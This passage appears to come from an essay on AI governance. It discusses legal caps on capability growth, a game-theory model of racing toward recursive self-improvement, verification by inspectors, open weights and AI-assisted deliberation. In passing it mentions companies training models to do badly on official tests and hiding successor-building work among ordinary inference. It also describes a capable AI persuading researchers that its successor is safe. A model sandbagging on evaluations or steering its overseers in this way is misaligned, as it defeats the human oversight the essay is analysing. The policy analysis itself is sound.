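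A legal limit on how fast AI capabilities may increase would be hard to write. Chan and colleagues suggest such a limit in their paper on an intelligence explosion, but it requires an agreed measure of capability. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving 1.1 to 2.9 times as fast as before, depending on how the tests were analysed. If a law had capped the pace at double the earlier one, Anthropic and the regulator could each have cited an analysis in their favour. A company could also train its models to do badly on the official tests. Legislators could instead regulate how AI is developed, for example by requiring that people choose the goals and approve each training run, but inspectors would then have to judge whether the approval was more than a formality.

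Elon Musk suggested a weaker form of restraint. According to Outlook India, he said research was unlikely to slow but companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. This might protect people from misuse, but it would do little to preserve later choice. Companies would still use their best systems internally to build successors, and existing laws give outsiders the least information about internal use.

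### Two developers and a button

People often describe the race between AI companies as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by going ahead whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if neither did. One example is Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) tests this description with a simple game.

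Two developers each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement. A developer that starts gains 1, but each process does expected damage r to each developer. If both start and the damage adds up, each receives 1 − 2r. If only one starts, it receives 1 − r and the other receives −r. If neither starts, both receive 0.

Starting changes a developer's own result by 1 − r, whatever the other does, so both start if r is below 1 and neither does if r is above 1. Both are better off starting than if neither started only when 1 − 2r is positive, so r must be below one half. The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma only when r is between one half and 1.

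Conitzer also considers the possibility that recursive self-improvement is either always disastrous or always safe, and nobody knows which. A second process would then add no risk to the first. A developer that starts receives 1 − r whether or not the other also starts, and one that holds back while the other starts receives −r. The table gives one developer's result in each case.

| Expected damage | Both start | Only this developer starts | Only the rival starts | Neither starts | Best choice |
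|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r = 1/4, adds up | 1/2 | 3/4 | −1/4 | 0 | Start, and both gain |
| r = 3/4, adds up | −1/2 | 1/4 | −3/4 | 0 | Start, though both lose |
| r = 3/2, adds up | −2 | −1/2 | −3/2 | 0 | Hold back |
| r = 3/2, does not add up | −1/2 | −1/2 | −3/2 | 0 | Do what the rival does |

Conitzer illustrates the last row with two neighbours who like candles and share a house that may be extremely flammable. If it is, one candle will burn the whole house down, so a person whose neighbour has already lit one might as well enjoy one too. Both would rather that nobody lit any. Conitzer suspects they could both end up lighting candles out of habit, because they have always lit small ones without trouble, but the shops now sell only very large ones. AI companies have likewise always built the next model as soon as they could.

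The argument that a rival will do it anyway has some force in the last row, but none in the row above it, where starting hurts a developer even if its rival has already started. So two people who agree that the risk is high can still disagree about whether to join a race if they disagree about whether a second process makes things worse. Conitzer thinks the truth is probably between the two.

The game assumes that the two developers value everything equally, move once and know r. In reality, an executive might gain a fortune from starting while the public bears most of the damage, so r could be well below 1 for the company and far above 1 for everyone else. The company would then start even though society as a whole would lose.

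Conitzer's main worry is that nobody knows how to estimate r. In October 2026 he joined a working group of AI safety experts whose task was to list the conditions under which recursive self-improvement would be acceptable. The suggestions ranged from fixing security holes in computer systems to preventing an AI from taking over most of the universe with space probes. He concluded that people had imagined very different outcomes. Some expected a more capable version of today's digital systems, some expected an AI that acts by itself in the physical world, and others expected an AI whose reasoning humans could not follow at all. A legislature setting conditions would face the same problem, because better computer security would help in the first case and hardly at all in the last.

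### What would inspectors have to establish?

Conitzer does not include inspections in his game, but it is easy to add them. Suppose two developers agree not to start, the damage adds up and r is 3/4. One cheats. An inspector catches it with probability p, and the other developer then starts as well. The cheat can expect

(1 − p) × 1/4 + p × (−1/2) = 1/4 − 3p/4

This is negative if p is above one third, so inspectors could make cheating unattractive without catching every violation. But the general threshold is (1 − r)/r, which rises to 82 percent if r is 0.55. The calculation also assumes that inspectors notice the cheating before the cheater gains a decisive lead.

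In the flammable house case, neither developer wants to start first, so inspections only have to reassure each that its rival won't start. When r is 3/2, a developer does better to hold back as long as it thinks its rival is less than one-third likely to start. Verification could therefore achieve a lot if both developers believed the danger was as great as in this case.

Inspections would reassure people only if inspectors knew where the large collections of chips are, what the chips are doing and how much people direct the work. Location is the easiest of these to find out, at least for the largest data centres, because they need a great deal of power.

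It is much harder to know what the chips are doing. An agent that repairs a customer's software and an agent that improves the code for a successor may use the same model on the same chips, so a company could hide the second kind of work among the first. By the rough estimate discussed earlier, one percent of OpenAI's inference chips could run the equivalent of 200,000 researchers, though they would also need compute for experiments. Inspectors who looked only for large training runs could easily miss this work.

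An inspector with access to a company's internal logs could probably tell the two kinds of work apart. Amodei considers embedded evaluators the key to verifying any commitment to slow down. But the logs contain valuable secrets, so companies would be reluctant to show them to a rival's government. Chan and colleagues say governments should prepare tools now, including ways to verify possible agreements. They also want data-centre operators to be able to pause particular research workloads in an emergency.

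Finally, inspectors would have to judge whether people still direct the research. Conitzer compares this to a judge deciding on bail after a computer has labelled the defendant "high-risk". If experienced judges tend to defer to a fairly simple system, researchers will find it hard to overrule a far more capable one that argues its successor is safe. A signature on every training run would satisfy the letter of a law, but inspectors would have to examine what the signatory understood to tell whether it satisfied the law's purpose.

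### The case against slowing down

President Trump rejected Amodei's call for a slowdown. "Whoever wins AI wins", he said, as quoted by the blogger Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. His administration's position can be framed as an argument about later choice. If the United States slows down and China does not, Americans in 2040 may have to make decisions under pressure from a more powerful rival. They could not undo that rival's military lead by voting, the way they could repeal a bad AI law.

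Amodei takes this risk seriously too. He wants any slowdown to preserve the American lead. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he supports restrictions on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. But these restrictions make an agreement harder. China's Global Times, as Alberto quotes it, described the plan as an attempt to "exclude China from the global AI governance system". A government told to stay behind has little reason to let foreign inspectors into its data centres. So far the two countries have agreed only on further talks and a channel for reporting incidents.

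Less careful developers could also catch up. Open-weight models recently trailed the best closed ones by about four months. If the leaders halved their pace and the followers kept theirs, the gap would close in about eight months. It would close more slowly, or not at all, if the followers make much of their progress by copying the leaders, because there would be less to copy. Either way, a slowdown among a few American companies would gain months rather than years unless others joined.

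Delay would do harm even if everyone joined. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. If he is right, each year of delay would lead to a great many deaths that AI could have prevented. He argues that pacing is not a halt and that progress would still seem fast. The harm would depend on how much medical research needs new models rather than more time with existing ones.

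Critics also object to who is proposing the rules. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked everyone to slow down. A slowdown then could preserve its lead. Companies that agree among themselves how fast to improve their products also look a lot like a cartel, and Amodei acknowledges that some kinds of coordination would be legally difficult without government support. Responding to Amodei's November essay, thezvi objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic accelerates the race it wants to make safer and that its safety standards are still far too low.

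In judging a rule, the burden it places on newcomers matters more than whether the motive behind it is sincere or selfish. Chan and colleagues would reserve the strictest reporting and auditing for companies at the frontier of AI R&D or above a set level of capability. This would spare small firms, though one with a brilliant idea could cross the threshold before it could afford the legal costs of complying.

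Giving a government the power to slow companies down could concentrate AI further, because officials could use that power to favour one company. An official could approve one company's training runs in a week and leave its rivals waiting for a year. After a few years, the favoured company might be the only supplier of frontier models, and friendly to the government. Legislators could reduce this danger by applying the same published thresholds to everyone, including the government's own projects, and by letting companies appeal to a court within days.

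An emergency power over AI research should also have an expiry date. The 20 years that Forethought suggests for major laws would be too long, and one year would be safer. To renew the power, the government would then have to persuade a majority that the emergency still existed. Laws that protect whistleblowers or guarantee access for evaluators should not expire in the same way, since companies would only have to delay the renewal for the protections to lapse.

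### Spreading the power to decide

Slowing down gives institutions more time but leaves the same people in charge of the chips. Other measures would let more people use capable AI or build their own. A government could, for example, give universities and public agencies some compute of their own. Even a small amount would allow them to check a company's claims and retrain open-weight models, though not to compete at the frontier. It would also give young researchers somewhere to learn to train models.

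Open-weight models spread power most widely, which is what worries their critics. In the summer of 2026, many in the industry signed an open letter defending open weights, but Anthropic did not. According to Willison (2026), it replied that it had never called for a ban on open weights, but it warned of cyberattacks and biological attacks and wanted a crackdown on companies that distil others' models on an industrial scale. Such a crackdown would protect developers from copying, but it would also prolong the period when only a few companies have the best systems. Restrictions on open weights are easiest to justify for models that could help someone cause a catastrophe. For models that process forms and draft letters, the benefit of open weights to later voters seems much larger than the risk.

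Chan and colleagues also want citizens and civil society to have timely access to AI systems for detecting, documenting and contesting unlawful uses of AI. If a ministry used a model to search for offences by the government's opponents, the opponents' lawyers would need a comparable model to show the pattern of targeting. Access through a company's website may be enough, as long as the company does not depend on the ministry for business.

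To protect voters from a state that no longer needs human officials, Chan and colleagues suggest requiring government AI systems to follow the law and telling the public what rules developers have trained them on. They also suggest that governments buy AI tools that strengthen the checks between branches. For example, a parliament could use its own system to examine how a ministry's model treats different groups of claimants. These measures would make it harder for a minister to misuse a benefits system unnoticed. But as the events in Seoul showed, officials can disagree about what the law requires when it matters most, so a requirement to follow the law has to specify whose interpretation the system accepts and what it does while a court decides. In many cases, it would probably be safest for the system to stop and wait for the ruling.

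None of these measures guarantees that the legislature of 2030 could replace its model. That would take an ordinary purchasing rule. Before connecting an essential service to a model, a ministry could be required to show that another model or a team of people can take over, and to show it again every year. This would be expensive because the ministry would pay for a fallback it hopes never to use. But almost any government could adopt the rule today without the cooperation of an AI company or another country.

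### Could AI help people decide faster?

If AI development speeds up, people could also try to speed up their own decisions. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) tested a language model as a mediator. Members of small groups in Britain each wrote their opinion on a political question. The model drafted several statements meant to express the group's shared view, predicted how each member would rank them and put forward the one likely to have the broadest support. The members then criticised this statement, and the model revised it.

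The experiments involved 5,734 people. Participants preferred the model's statements to a human mediator's 56 percent of the time and found them clearer and less biased. Group members' views often moved closer together, and the statements took account of dissenting opinions instead of repeating the majority's. The results were similar with a representative sample of the British public.

A preference of 56 to 44 is fairly small, and the human mediators were not professionals. The model's more important advantage is that it could mediate thousands of groups in one afternoon, which no government could afford to do with human mediators. A legislature might learn within days what informed citizens in every district would accept.

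The method only helps people find words they can agree on. It does not check whether those words rest on correct facts, and agreement among badly informed people could be harmful. The researchers worked at Google DeepMind. If its model drafted the public's view on how to regulate the company, small choices of wording could favour it in ways that no single group would notice. Citizens' assemblies could reduce this risk by using several companies' models and also letting members write their own statements. People also need time to change their minds, and it is unclear how much of that time a faster mediator can save.

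The table lists the main measures by the mechanism that each would mostly address.

| Measure | Mechanism it addresses | Status in December 2026 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indicators of AI R&D automation | Loss of understanding | Proposal; some companies publish a few figures | Companies measure themselves |
| California's SB 53 | Loss of understanding | In force | Regulators get summaries they cannot check |
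| New York's RAISE Act | Loss of understanding | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | "Extensive" internal use has no definition |
| EU code of practice | Loss of understanding | In use, but companies choose whether to sign | Detailed reports cover only models on the market |
| Embedded evaluators | Loss of understanding, inherited traits | Anthropic has begun; OpenAI has promised to follow | The company can end the access |
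| Verified slowdown | Speed | No agreement, and the US president is opposed | Secret research can look like ordinary use |
| Open-weight models | Concentrated compute | Available, some months behind the leaders | Nobody can recall a dangerous one |
| Government AI that follows the law | Less need for human labour | Proposal | Officials may disagree about what the law is |
| Yearly test of a fallback | Less need for human labour, loss of understanding | Possible under ordinary purchasing rules | Ministries pay for something they may never use |
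| Expiry dates on emergency powers | Concentrated power | Proposal | A real emergency may outlast the deadline |
| AI-assisted deliberation | Speed | Researchers have tested it in experiments | The model's developer could influence the result |
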